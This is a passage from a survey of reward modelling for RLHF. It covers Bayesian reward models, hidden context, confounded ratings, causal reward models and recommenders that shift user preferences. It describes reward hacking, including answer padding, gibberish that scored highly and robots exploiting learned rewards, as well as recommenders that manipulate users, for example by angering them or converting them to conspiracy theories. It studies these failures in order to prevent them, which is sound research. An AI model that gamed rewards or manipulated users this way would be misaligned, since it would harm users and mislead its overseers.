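| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

In one example, the prompt is a request for an encyclopedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The article is helpful but harmful, so its score has a high mean and a high variance, and the cautious version ranks the refusal higher.

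All of the improvement comes from the caution, since both new versions did worse than the standard one when they ranked responses by their means. The researchers tested the reward models only on pairs of responses and did not train a chatbot with them. Caution also penalises any response that raters disagree about. In the Pell Grant example, the lowest value anyone gives the information is −1, so a cautious chatbot would also leave it out, even if the network had learned the distribution perfectly.

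The network may not learn the score distributions perfectly. The loss treats the scores of the two responses as independent, but the same rater judges both, and Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open when the method recovers the true distributions. In *Preference Learning in Alignment*, a talk about this work, Hadfield-Menell describes detecting hidden context as the method's main use. High variance is a reason for developers to examine their data and perhaps to record more about the raters.

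Other researchers try to keep the groups' preferences separate. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, infer a hidden variable for each user, so that the reward model can score the same response differently for different people. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* treats each group's preferences as a separate objective and looks for policies that can't be improved for one group without making another worse off. In the example with three responses, this rules out C, because everyone prefers B to C, but it does not choose between A and B.

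### Uncertainty from limited data

A reward model can also be wrong because it has seen too few comparisons. Training the language model makes such errors matter more, because training searches for whatever text scores highest. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a heavily trained model had to name a company that gives back to its community. It repeated words like "quality", "integrity" and "compliance". The reward model scored this response 7.1, while a larger reward model, which the researchers used as a stand-in for human judgement, scored it −0.9.

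To address this, they estimate a posterior over the reward model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Computing the posterior exactly is infeasible, so they use the Laplace approximation. They first train the reward model as usual to find the most probable weights, then measure how quickly the posterior probability falls as the weights move away from that point. The data determine the weights tightly in directions where a small change would make the observed choices much less probable, and leave them uncertain in directions where it would make hardly any difference. The approximate posterior is a normal distribution centered on the most probable weights, and it is wider in directions where the weights are more uncertain. To keep the calculation manageable, they apply it only to a small set of weights added for fine-tuning.

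Each response then has a normal distribution of scores, with the usual score as its mean. The variance is large if the score depends on weights that the data left uncertain, which is more likely for text unlike the training data. Yang and colleagues subtract a penalty:

penalised score = score − k × variance

Suppose an ordinary response scores 3 with variance 0.5 and a strange one scores 4 with variance 3. Subtracting k times the variance, with k = 0.5, gives penalised scores of 2.75 and 2.5, so the ordinary response ranks higher.

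In their experiment, the larger reward model acted as the rater, labelling the training data for a small one. A language model wrote 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the small reward model was used to pick the best of n. With the standard version, the larger model's scores for the chosen responses eventually fell as n grew. The penalty reduced this decline considerably, and a simpler remedy, averaging several separately trained reward models, also helped. Because all the labels came from one model, the experiment included no disagreement between raters.

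Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the penalty does not follow from Bayesian inference alone. Let λ be the strength of the penalty that keeps the language model close to its original behaviour. A common way of deriving RLHF from Bayes' rule treats e^(r/λ) as the probability that a response is optimal. Averaging this probability over the uncertain score r gives an effective score of

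λ log E[e^(r/λ)]

which is at least as high as the average score, so uncertainty counts in a response's favour. To get a penalty, Hahami and colleagues imagine an adversary who may change the distribution of scores but pays a price for moving it away from the posterior. The effective score is then

−λ log E[e^(−r/λ)]

If the posterior is normal, this equals the mean minus k times the variance, as in Yang and colleagues' penalty, with k = 1/(2λ).

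Suppose λ = 1 and eight of ten reward models give a response a score of 4, while the other two give it −2. The average score is 2.8, the first formula gives 3.78 and the second gives −0.40. Both formulas approach the average as λ grows, and the second approaches the lowest score, −2, as λ shrinks.

The penalty, like the worst-case planning in Lavaland, is an extra precaution against an imperfect posterior. The Laplace approximation widens the distribution of scores for the gibberish but leaves the average at 7.1.

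The penalty also depends on an accurate estimate of the variance. Hahami and colleagues calculate that an estimate from five reward models has a typical error of 71 per cent. They also note earlier evidence that separately trained reward models can share the same faults, which would make their agreement misleading. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared the common ways of measuring a reward model's uncertainty and found that the size of the network and the model that training started from mattered most. The paper concludes that most earlier studies would have done better to start from a network already tuned for scoring responses.

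Uncertainty can also guide data collection. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies the Laplace approximation to the roughly 512 weights in a reward model's last layer and uses the resulting uncertainty estimates to choose which comparisons to show people next.

### Two Bayesian reward models from 2026

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) builds a response's score from many non-negative features. Each response has its own feature values, but all responses share one list of weights. The network learns distributions for both, with priors that push most of them towards zero, so a feature counts only if it helps explain raters' choices.

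With 40,000 training comparisons and the small language model Gemma 2B, accuracy rose from 64.5 to 72.5 per cent on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and from 70.3 to 83.6 per cent on a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The correlation between a response's score and its length fell from 0.49 to 0.12 on examples where the worse response was deliberately longer. (The next section explains why reward models learn to favour length.) Two experts compared 50 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair from the original chatbot and one from a chatbot trained with this kind of reward model. On average, they preferred the new chatbot's answer 51 per cent of the time and the original's 31 per cent.

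It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from the posterior. InfoRM, a rival method that filters irrelevant information out of the network's features, scored 71.2 and 83.9 per cent on the same two tests. The benefit may come mainly from making the network rely on fewer features. The gain was much smaller for a strong reward model with 8 billion weights, whose RewardBench score rose from 93.1 to 93.6.

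*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) puts the posterior on the probability that a rater prefers one response to the other, instead of on the network's weights. The network outputs two numbers for each response, one for its quality and one for the strength of the evidence. It also reads up to 16 example comparisons that reflect the preferences it should apply. These examples can reveal some of the hidden context by showing what a particular person or group cares about. With more examples, accuracy on the RM-Bench test rose from 60.5 to 70.8 per cent.

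Their training loss also discourages certainty by pulling the posterior towards a uniform prior. At the strongest setting they tried, the best possible prediction for a pair whose outcome the network has seen is 2/3 with one example comparison and 17/18 with sixteen. The standard loss has no such limit because, if raters always choose the same response, it keeps falling as the score difference grows.

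### What these posteriors leave out

All three Bayesian reward models keep the Bradley–Terry formula, so their posteriors account for uncertainty from limited data but not for errors in the formula. Suppose that 1,000 raters compare each pair in the example with A, B and C. The Laplace approximation then puts B's score 0.31 above A's, with a standard deviation of about 0.06. The posterior therefore assigns almost all its probability to most people preferring B to A, although 600 of the 1,000 raters who compared them chose A. With more data, the standard deviation shrinks and the penalty for uncertainty disappears, but the error remains because the model is misspecified, as in the broken coffee machine example.

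Hong, Tang and Wang's example comparisons could reduce this error if they came from one group of raters. Unless something separates the groups, a posterior over scores cannot represent the possibility that no single set of scores fits everyone.

### Near-certain preferences

The Bradley–Terry formula has another weakness when some preferences are nearly unanimous. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, studied how a change in one preference affects the formula's predictions about others. The formula requires odds to multiply:

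odds(A over C) = odds(A over B) × odds(B over C)

Suppose people choose dogs over birds 99 per cent of the time and birds over cats 2 per cent of the time, but nobody has compared dogs with cats. Two reward models learn slightly different probabilities that people choose dogs over birds.

| Dogs over birds | Birds over cats | Predicted: dogs over cats |
|---|---|---|
| 98.01% | 2% | 50% |
| 99.99% | 2% | 99.5% |

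The learned probabilities differ by two percentage points, but the predictions differ by almost 50. Near certainty, a small change in probability requires a large change in score. The scores for dogs and birds differ by 3.9 in the first row and 9.2 in the second, while those for cats and birds differ by 3.9 in both. Xu and Kankanhalli proved that this instability has no upper limit and that it affects every smooth model in which the probability of a choice depends only on the difference between two scores.

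Xu and Kankanhalli then trained a language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on artificial comparisons of pets, using direct preference optimisation, which fits the language model to the comparisons without a separate reward model. Every dataset favoured the first animal over the second in 99 per cent of their comparisons. They varied how often the second beat the third and never compared the first with the third. Small changes in the data moved the model's preference between the first and third from near 0 to near 1. Some of these jumps occurred where the theory did not predict them, which they tentatively attribute to the model's existing biases and to difficulties in training.

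Developers may want a chatbot to reject dangerous answers with near certainty, but teaching it such strong preferences can make its other preferences unpredictable. Xu and Kankanhalli suggest that accepting this instability may be reasonable for a model that only blocks unsafe behaviour in a narrow area, while a general-purpose model may need weaker preferences. Asking raters to rank three or more responses at once also reduces the instability, but these rankings cost more to collect.

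A posterior over scores could reveal this problem, because it would stay wide until there were the many comparisons needed to tell 98 per cent from 99.99 per cent. It would not help if the raters belong to groups with different preferences. In the example with A, B and C, everyone prefers B to C and 60 per cent prefer A to B. A reward model trained on only those two comparisons would predict that almost everyone prefers A to C, even though 40 per cent of the raters like A least.

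## Confounded preference data and causal reward models

A company that collects comparisons from its own users does not control who rates what, because users write prompts about things they know or need and then judge the answers. The Bradley–Terry loss does not correct for this, so a reward model trained with it fits whatever pattern the ratings show, whether it comes from the answers or from the people who judged them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use causal inference to work out when such ratings reveal what people would prefer.

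### Ratings as the outcomes of a treatment

Their account borrows from the analysis of drug trials. Each patient has two potential outcomes, one with the drug and one without it, but researchers see only one. In preference data, the treatment is a prompt with two responses, and the outcome is the rater's verdict. Each person therefore has a potential verdict for every prompt and pair of responses they might have seen. A reward model has to predict the average of these verdicts, even for responses nobody has rated, from data that contain only a few verdicts per person.

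The first three assumptions in the table guarantee that the average verdict observed for a given prompt and pair of responses equals the average verdict the whole population would give. The other two replace positivity when the treatments are texts.

| Assumption | What it requires | Ordinary data collection |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The recorded verdict is the one the person would give to that prompt and those responses | Usually satisfies it |
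| No confounding | Who rates which texts is unrelated to what they would prefer | Breaks it when users write the prompts they rate |
| Positivity | Every prompt and pair of responses has some chance of appearing | Breaks it, because there are far too many possible texts |
| Latent sufficiency | A limited set of features determines how much people like a response | May break it, since nobody has a complete list of features |
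| Latent positivity | Every combination of those features has some chance of appearing | Comes close to breaking it when features nearly always go together |

With the latent assumptions, a reward model can predict the verdict on a new pair of responses from verdicts on other pairs with the same features. These features have to include features of the prompt, because the prompt often changes what makes a response good. For example, people want more brevity in a summary than in a story. If the prompt only added the same amount to both responses' scores, its effect would cancel out when the scores were compared.

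These assumptions are sufficient but not necessary. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that weaker assumptions may suffice with data from several environments, much as watching an agent in two environments helped identify its rewards.

### Users who rate answers to their own prompts

Suppose that 20 per cent of a chatbot's users are experts, and that they write 80 per cent of the technical prompts. Each prompt gets one answer full of jargon and one in plain language. Experts prefer the jargon 90 per cent of the time and other users 20 per cent of the time. The share of ratings that favour jargon is

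0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76

If the company instead assigned technical prompts to its users at random, the share would be

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34

A reward model trained on the users' own prompts would score the jargon 1.15 higher than the plain answer. If prompts were assigned at random, it would score the jargon 0.66 lower. Expertise is a confounder because it affects both which prompts people rate and which answers they choose. A million more ratings collected in the same way would only measure the 76 per cent more precisely.

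The error is the product of two differences:

(experts' share of raters − experts' share of users) × (experts' preference − other users' preference) = 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42

It disappears if experts are no more common among the raters than among all users, or if the two groups have the same taste.

The 76 per cent figure is right for a chatbot that answers technical prompts only for the people who write them, but wrong if the company uses the same reward model for technical material that all its users will read.

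If the company records who is an expert, it can calculate the preference within each group and weight it by the group's share of users, which again gives 34 per cent. This works only if some non-experts write technical prompts and have the same preferences as other non-experts. If experts wrote every technical prompt, the observed preference would be 90 per cent, and the figure for all users could be anywhere from 18 to 98 per cent.

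Even with random assignment, 34 per cent is an average over two groups that disagree, so the hidden context described in the previous section remains.

### An experiment with helpful and harmless prompts

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how much confounding matters using the conversations that Siththaranjan and colleagues had studied. Half were rated for helpfulness, and their prompts are mostly ordinary requests. The other half were rated for harmlessness, and their prompts are mostly attempts to provoke harmful answers. A reward model trained on these conversations has no examples of how someone who cares about helpfulness would judge the answers to a harmful prompt.

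Siththaranjan and colleagues had added artificial verdicts for these missing cases. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could therefore vary how often the rater's objective matched the kind of prompt, from 50 per cent, which means no confounding, to 100 per cent, as in the original data. They built six training sets of 30,000 comparisons each and trained three kinds of reward model, all of which received the rater's objective as an input:

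- The base model treats the objective as one more input alongside the text.
- The multihead model first turns the text into a list of numbers without using the objective, then scores that list with a separate part of the network for each objective.
- The adversarial model adds another network that tries to guess the rater's objective from the list. Training changes the list to make the guess fail, which discourages the model from storing the kind of prompt.

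The table gives their accuracy on new comparisons, where guessing would give 50 per cent. In "mismatched" comparisons, the rater's objective doesn't fit the kind of prompt.

| Training prompts that match the objective | Base, mismatched | Multihead, mismatched | Adversarial, mismatched | Adversarial, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 66.3% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 67.9% |
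| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 68.4% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 68.4% |

With complete confounding, all three models did little better than guessing on mismatched comparisons, and the causally inspired designs did not help. The theory predicts this, because the data contain no examples from which a model could learn to judge these comparisons. A developer who tested only on matched comparisons would not notice the problem, because the adversarial model was as accurate on them with complete confounding as at any other setting.

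Between these extremes, the adversarial model did best, but it also beat the base model by 3.7 points when there was no confounding, so part of its advantage comes from a better design in general. The adversarial step itself helped more when there was confounding. It added 2.7 points to the multihead model's accuracy when 80 per cent of the prompts matched, compared with 0.8 points without confounding.

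The experiment was also easier than the real problem because the models were given each rater's objective, which companies seldom know. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest inferring it from users' histories or asking raters to explain their choices.

### Features that accompany good answers

Confounding concerns who rates the answers, but a reward model can also go wrong because of what the answers contain. Even if every rater has the same preferences, the model may learn to reward a feature that usually accompanies what people like.

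Length is the best-known example. Suppose raters always choose the more complete of two answers, which is also the longer one in 90 per cent of pairs. A reward model that only counted words would agree with the raters 90 per cent of the time. Using any feature that predicts the choice lowers the training loss, and length is much easier to detect than completeness. A language model trained on the reward model's scores can then raise them by padding its answers without making them more complete.

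Only the remaining 10 per cent of pairs can teach the reward model the difference. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar studied this situation with two features, truthfulness and following instructions. They defined the true reward as a quarter of the first score plus three quarters of the second, and varied the correlation between them in the training data. If the two features are normally distributed, they favour different answers in a fraction

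½ − arcsin(correlation) / π

of pairs. This is 50 per cent when the correlation is 0, but 30 per cent at 0.6 and 14 per cent at 0.9. Pairs in which both features favour the same answer reveal nothing about how much each one matters.

As the correlation in training rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy fell only from 69.3 to 67.6 per cent on similar new pairs, but from 64.5 to 57.8 per cent on pairs where the features favoured different answers. The correlation is 0.63 in the full dataset these examples came from.

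*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) had already shown that this can go badly wrong in robotics. The researchers trained reward models on up to 52,326 comparisons of simulated robots' movements. A program made the comparisons using a known true reward. The researchers then trained one robot to maximise the learned reward and another to maximise the true one.

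| Task | Accuracy of learned reward on test comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching a patient's itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the training examples showed the spoon approaching the mouth from the front. The reward model learned that the spoon should move towards the back of the head, not that it should be close to the mouth. Both rules reward the spoon's approach to the mouth, but the learned rule gives a higher score to a spoon behind the patient's head than to one that feeds them. In the reaching task, fast movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, so the robot folded its arm and spun.

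The learned rewards were higher for these failures than for the behaviour of the robots trained on the true reward, so the fault was in the reward models and not in the training of the robots. The test comparisons had not revealed this because they came from the same kinds of movement as the training data. Maximising the learned reward took the robots to situations that neither the training nor the test data covered.

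Tien and colleagues also tested what makes this worse. Removing irrelevant measurements, such as the speed of the joints, greatly improved the reaching robot's performance. It did not help the feeding robot, because the position of the spoon is relevant and the reward model had learned the wrong rule for it. When the reward model had no information about the food, the robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food on the way, and its success rate fell from 97 to 4 per cent. When the researchers penalised behaviour unlike the training data, as companies do with language models, the robot performed even worse.

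### Reward models that try to isolate causes

One remedy is to add comparisons in which only one good feature changes. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2025), a language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites an answer to make one of these qualities better or worse while changing as little else as possible, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version.

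These rewrites are imperfect, since a clearer answer may also be longer. Srivastava and colleagues therefore attach the same two answers to an unrelated question and label the pair a tie. Neither answer is any use for the new question, so a difference in their scores must come from something like length or style. For a tie, the loss is

−½ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)]

where d is the difference between the two scores. It is smallest when d = 0, so training pushes the scores together.

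With the language model Gemma-2-9B, this method raised average accuracy on RewardBench to 87.8 per cent, compared with 81.2 for standard training and 82.5 for an earlier method of adding comparisons. The largest gains over the earlier method were in safety and reasoning. Accuracy did not improve in every category, and on difficult chat questions it fell from 69.2 to 65.8 per cent when the researchers used Bradley–Terry scores instead of a model that compares two answers directly.

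The strongest evidence for the new reward model comes from a test that alters prompts and answers without changing their meaning, for example by paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text. The model was more accurate than the earlier method's on 21 of the 23 kinds of alteration, although none of them appeared in its training data.

Another approach changes the network instead of the data. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits the network's internal description of a response into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part. Its reward model, CausalRM, calculates the score from the causal part alone. A second network is trained to predict raters' choices from the non-causal part, and training removes from that part whatever makes this possible. The two parts together must still allow the original description to be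 reconstructed, so the model cannot just discard information.

The researchers used CausalRM to train a language model to solve mathematics problems. The model gave the right final answer to 74.0 per cent of problems like those in training and 89.6 per cent of problems from other sources. These figures are 1.5 and 1.1 percentage points higher than with the best rival method, and more than 6 points higher than with a standard reward model. A language model trained with InfoRM, the filtering method from the previous section, gave the right final answer to only 48.0 per cent of the first set because it learned to exploit InfoRM.

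They also created an artificial bias by adding the words "Sure, here is the response:" to 80 per cent of the chosen answers and 20 per cent of the rejected ones. When they tested the reward models on answers with these words added at random, the standard model's accuracy was 11.4 points lower than without the artificial bias, while CausalRM's was only 1.7 points lower.

Raters can also say why they chose something. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who wants a robot to pick up a box large enough for toys. In every comparison, the large box is red and the small one is blue, so the person's choices fit a preference for large boxes and a preference for red ones equally well. The reason "because it is larger" distinguishes between them.

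Their method turns the stated reason into a direction in the space of vectors that the network uses to represent the robot's behaviour. It splits each vector into a component along this direction and a remainder. Training makes the first component explain the person's choice. In the stricter version, training also penalises any difference between the rewards that the two options get from their remainders. If colour contributes to the remainder, the penalty reduces its influence.

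Hwang and colleagues tested this on simulated robots that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red in some tasks and always blue in others, and the test swapped the colours. For picking up a cube, accuracy on the swapped colours was 54 per cent with ordinary training on that task, 60 per cent with ordinary training on two tasks, and 82 per cent with reasons. Accuracy was still 78 per cent when only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason.

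A program generated the reasons in these experiments, and they were always true. People may not know why they chose something, or may give a more respectable reason than the real one. A reward model that relies on their explanations needs the same kind of normative assumption as any other method that treats speech as evidence of preferences.

### What makes a feature a cause

All of these methods need a way to decide which features matter. Srivastava and colleagues leave this to a language model and assume that the true reward depends only on the qualities it lists. If the list omits something people care about, such as warmth, the added comparisons do not train the reward model to value that quality, and the ties may train the model to ignore it.

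CausalRM has no list, but its training data contain only texts and ratings. If longer answers usually win, length helps predict the ratings, and nothing in the training objective marks it as non-causal. The method limits how much information the causal part can hold, which may explain why it resisted the artificial bias. But this limit favours features that predict ratings efficiently, not necessarily those that cause them.

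Even perfect knowledge of what causes the ratings would not determine which of those causes a reward model should keep. Some raters may choose longer answers because they are longer. Length would then be a cause of their choices, and a correct causal model of the ratings would have to include it. Removing length from the reward requires another normative assumption, that these raters are making a mistake.

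*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) makes a much stronger claim, that the exploitation of reward models is "precisely" a failure of causal reasoning with a statistical remedy. The proposed remedy is an instrumental variable, something that randomly changes the quality of responses and affects people's preferences only through that quality. Fokoué suggests assigning response templates at random to control the format. But a template also changes how a response looks, so if raters care about format, it affects their preferences directly, which an instrumental variable must not do. The feeding robot is another difficulty for the claim, because its reward model used a relevant feature and went wrong in a region where it had no data.

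Tests of these methods also tend to use biases that researchers already know about. The checks on CausalRM covered length and one added phrase. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu et al., 2026) looks for unknown biases by training a language model to suggest features that a reward model responds to. A suggested feature passes if adding it to the lower-scoring answer raises that answer's score and removing it from the higher-scoring answer lowers that answer's score. Even with the best version of the method, fewer than half of the suggestions passed both tests. Someone still has to judge which confirmed features are biases and which are part of a good answer.

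### Collecting better comparisons

*Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* argues that stating causal assumptions openly is useful because it shows when the data cannot support a conclusion. Where the assumptions are doubtful, it suggests reporting a range of possible answers, like the 18 to 98 per cent in the jargon example, or using sensitivity analysis to work out how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to overturn a conclusion.

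Suppose the company knows that experts make up 20 per cent of its users and write 80 per cent of the technical prompts, but it cannot tell which raters are experts. By the formula for the error, the share of all users who prefer jargon is

0.76 − 0.6 × (experts' preference − other users' preference)

This falls below one half if the two groups' preferences differ by more than 43 percentage points. The company can then ask whether a difference that large is plausible, perhaps by surveying a few dozen people from each group. In the example, the difference is 70 points.

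The most reliable solution is to assign prompts and responses at random to a representative group of people, which Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call the gold standard. This costs more than having users rate answers to their own prompts during ordinary use, because a company usually has to recruit and pay people to rate answers to prompts they did not write. Random assignment also works less well for technical prompts. Someone without medical training can say which of two answers about a drug they prefer but may not know which is correct, so their rating is poor evidence of which answer would help them.

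A company may not need to randomise everything. In the experiment with helpful and harmless prompts, the adversarial model's accuracy on mismatched comparisons rose by 5.4 points when the share of mismatched training prompts rose from zero to 10 per cent, but by only another 4.8 points when the share rose from 10 to 50 per cent. The base model gained 1.0 point from the first 10 per cent, so a small randomised sample helps a reward model much more if the model is designed to use it. All of this assumes people's preferences stay the same while the model learns them, which may not be true for a chatbot that talks to the same people every day.

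## Machines that can change the preferences they learn

A recommender system chooses posts for a user and typically earns a reward for each click. It can get more clicks by learning what the user likes, or by changing what the user likes. Suppose someone clicks on 50 per cent of gardening posts and 30 per cent of angry political posts, but ten political posts in a row would make them angry enough to click on 80 per cent of any that follow. Over ten posts, gardening gets 5 clicks and politics gets 3. Over 100 posts, gardening gets 50 clicks and politics gets 10 × 0.3 + 90 × 0.8 = 75. A recommender that plans at least 17 posts ahead gets more clicks by making the user angry.

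The models described so far do not include machines that change the user's preferences. Bayesian IRL assumes that the reward function stays the same while evidence accumulates, and in an assistance game no action can alter θ. If the machine can alter preferences, neither more data nor removing confounding from the ratings will solve the problem. A machine that observes the angry user will correctly infer that they now prefer political posts. The instruction "maximise the user's reward" is also incomplete, because the user would score the same posts differently before and after the change.

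### A test for incentives

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) analyses the recommender with a causal influence diagram, which is a causal diagram with a decision node for what the machine chooses, utility nodes for what it tries to maximise, and chance nodes for everything else. Here the decision is which posts to show, and the utility is clicks.

| Arrow | Meaning |
|---|---|
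| Original opinions → model of opinions | The system has learned about the user from past data |
| Model of opinions → posts | It uses this model to choose posts |
| Posts → clicks | Some posts attract more clicks than others |
| Original opinions → later opinions | People tend to keep their opinions |
| Posts → later opinions | What people read can change their opinions |
| Later opinions → clicks | People click on what suits their current opinions |

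A machine has an "instrumental control incentive" over a variable if it can gain or lose utility through its influence on that variable. To isolate this influence, Everitt and colleagues use a counterfactual, asking how often the user would click on the posts actually shown if different posts had shaped their opinions. In the example, the angry user clicks on 80 per cent of political posts. If gardening posts had shaped their opinions instead, they would click on only 30 per cent of the political posts. The recommender gains the other 50 percentage points by changing the user's opinions.

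The test needs only the diagram. A control incentive over a variable X is possible if and only if a directed path runs

decision → … → X → … → utility

If there is no such path, there is no incentive, whatever the probabilities are. If there is one, some probabilities that fit the diagram would create an incentive, though the actual ones may not. The user's later opinions are on such a path, because posts affect opinions and opinions affect clicks, but the original opinions are not, because later posts can't change them.

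Everitt and colleagues then change the utility so that the recommender earns a reward for *predicted* clicks, which a separately trained model computes from the user's original opinions. Posts still affect later opinions, but no arrow leads from those opinions to predicted clicks, so the path is gone. A political post is worth 0.3 and a gardening post 0.5 however angry the user becomes, so the recommender gains nothing by making them angry.

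This works only if the predictions concern the original user. If engineers keep retraining the model on the latest clicks, posts can affect opinions, which affect the training data and, through it, future predictions. This restores the path. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the system offered it on its own. They also note that the diagram does not show how strong an incentive is, and that the analysis depends on knowing the causal relationships.

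The same test applies beyond recommenders. *MONA* (2025) uses it on agents trained to consider only each action's immediate reward and an approval score. The paper proves that these agents, unlike ordinary reinforcement learning agents, have no incentive to control later states.

### Objectives that ignore one path

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalise the redesign. They call part of the environment "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to harm it deliberately. A person's political beliefs are one example. A path-specific objective scores an action a by the reward it would bring if the delicate part Z were unaffected by it:

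score(a) = E[reward if the machine does a, but Z develops as it would under a default action]

In one illustration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path is worth 1 and the short path is worth 10, but a person is blocking the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them in and takes the short path. If the person's position is designated as delicate, the agent evaluates its plans as if the person would stay where they are, so pushing gains it nothing and it takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path and has no motive to pull them out.

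To use this method, designers must draw the right diagram, decide which parts are delicate, observe those parts at least partly, and estimate how they would have developed by default. Beyond a single step, experiments alone cannot identify the effects that the objective requires, although a simulation can compute them. Farquhar and colleagues offer three approximations: simulate a default policy that the designers trust, assume a rule for how preferences drift, or hold preferences fixed at their current value, as the recommender rewarded for predicted clicks does.

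The delicate part must also be "stable", meaning that accidental influence is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with a simulated recommender whose users become more interested in whatever topics they see. Path-specific training, which removes the incentive to change users' preferences, slowed the drift with no meaningful loss of accuracy but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they showed users the same topics more often.

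### Measuring the shift and penalising it

Another approach is to predict, before deploying a recommender, how it would change its users' preferences. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network on records of what users saw and chose. The network estimates each user's preferences and how they change, so it can simulate how the same users would respond to a new recommender.

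The researchers judge the predicted changes by comparing them with two "safe" alternatives. Users either keep their initial preferences or change as they would if the recommendations were random, which the researchers call the natural shift. A penalised recommender maximises the sum of three values for the chosen items, calculated from the user's current preferences, their initial preferences and the preferences they would have under the natural shift.

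They tested this on simulated users, with 10,000 histories of ten choices each. Some preferences made users more predictable, so a recommender could gain by moving users towards those preferences. The table shows the average total value of the items users chose. The short-sighted recommenders maximise only the immediate score, while the far-sighted ones plan ahead.

| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
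|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Far-sighted, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted recommender without a penalty scored highest when judged by the preferences its users ended up with, but its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by the preferences they started with. The penalty made that value positive but reduced the value by current preferences by 30 per cent. The improvement in the last two columns is unsurprising, since the penalised system was designed to maximise them.

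Carroll and colleagues also trained a far-sighted, penalised recommender entirely on users simulated by the network. Its three scores totalled 15.52, close to the 16.05 of the one trained on the "real" simulated users. But the network overestimated the total for the corresponding recommender without a penalty, predicting 7.17 when it was actually 3.36. It correctly ranked the penalised recommender higher but understated the difference. The researchers acknowledge that they chose a setting in which manipulation is rewarded, and that their method needs a model of how users make choices.

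### Which self should count

The penalty gives equal weight to three versions of the same person, without an argument that this is the right balance. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this choice in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They extend the usual sequential decision problem by making the person's reward function part of the state, so that the machine's actions can change it. The reward for an action can then depend on which version of the person evaluates it.

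In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially gives this a reward of −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives it +100. If each round is scored by Bob's preferences at the time, three rounds total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the system should convert him. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one.

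Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose evaluation should count.

| Whose evaluation counts | What this permits or prevents |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Permits converting Bob, whose later approval outweighs his first objection |
| The person at the end | Permits any influence that the person eventually approves of, however they felt before |
| The person at the start | Permits making Derek a miserable poet, and keeping Bob a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one |
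| The person as they would have become without the machine | Can still permit harmful influence, and gives up on helping people improve on that path |
| The person at each moment, if the machine leaves the development of their preferences unchanged | Prevents influence, but may leave the machine almost nothing to do |
| The person now, ignoring all later moments | Permits clickbait, which gains a click now and loses trust later |
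| An idealised or otherwise privileged self | Depends on which self the designers choose, and can still lead the person away from it |
| Every possible self, each of whom must do at least as well as without the machine | Permits influence only when all the selves accept it, which often leaves only inaction |

The methods described earlier already involve a choice, usually unstated, about which version of a person should have authority. Predicting clicks from original opinions gives authority to the person at the start. Simulating a default policy gives it to the person as they would have become without the machine. Reinforcement learning from human feedback comes closest to giving it to the person at the end, since raters judge a response after it may have persuaded them. Evans and colleagues also made this choice when they treated a doughnut eater's undiscounted values as the true ones.

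Derek's case also shows a limit of the path test. A machine that serves his initial ambition makes him miserable as a side effect of making him a poet, even though it does not need to change his preferences and his later misery does not affect its reward.

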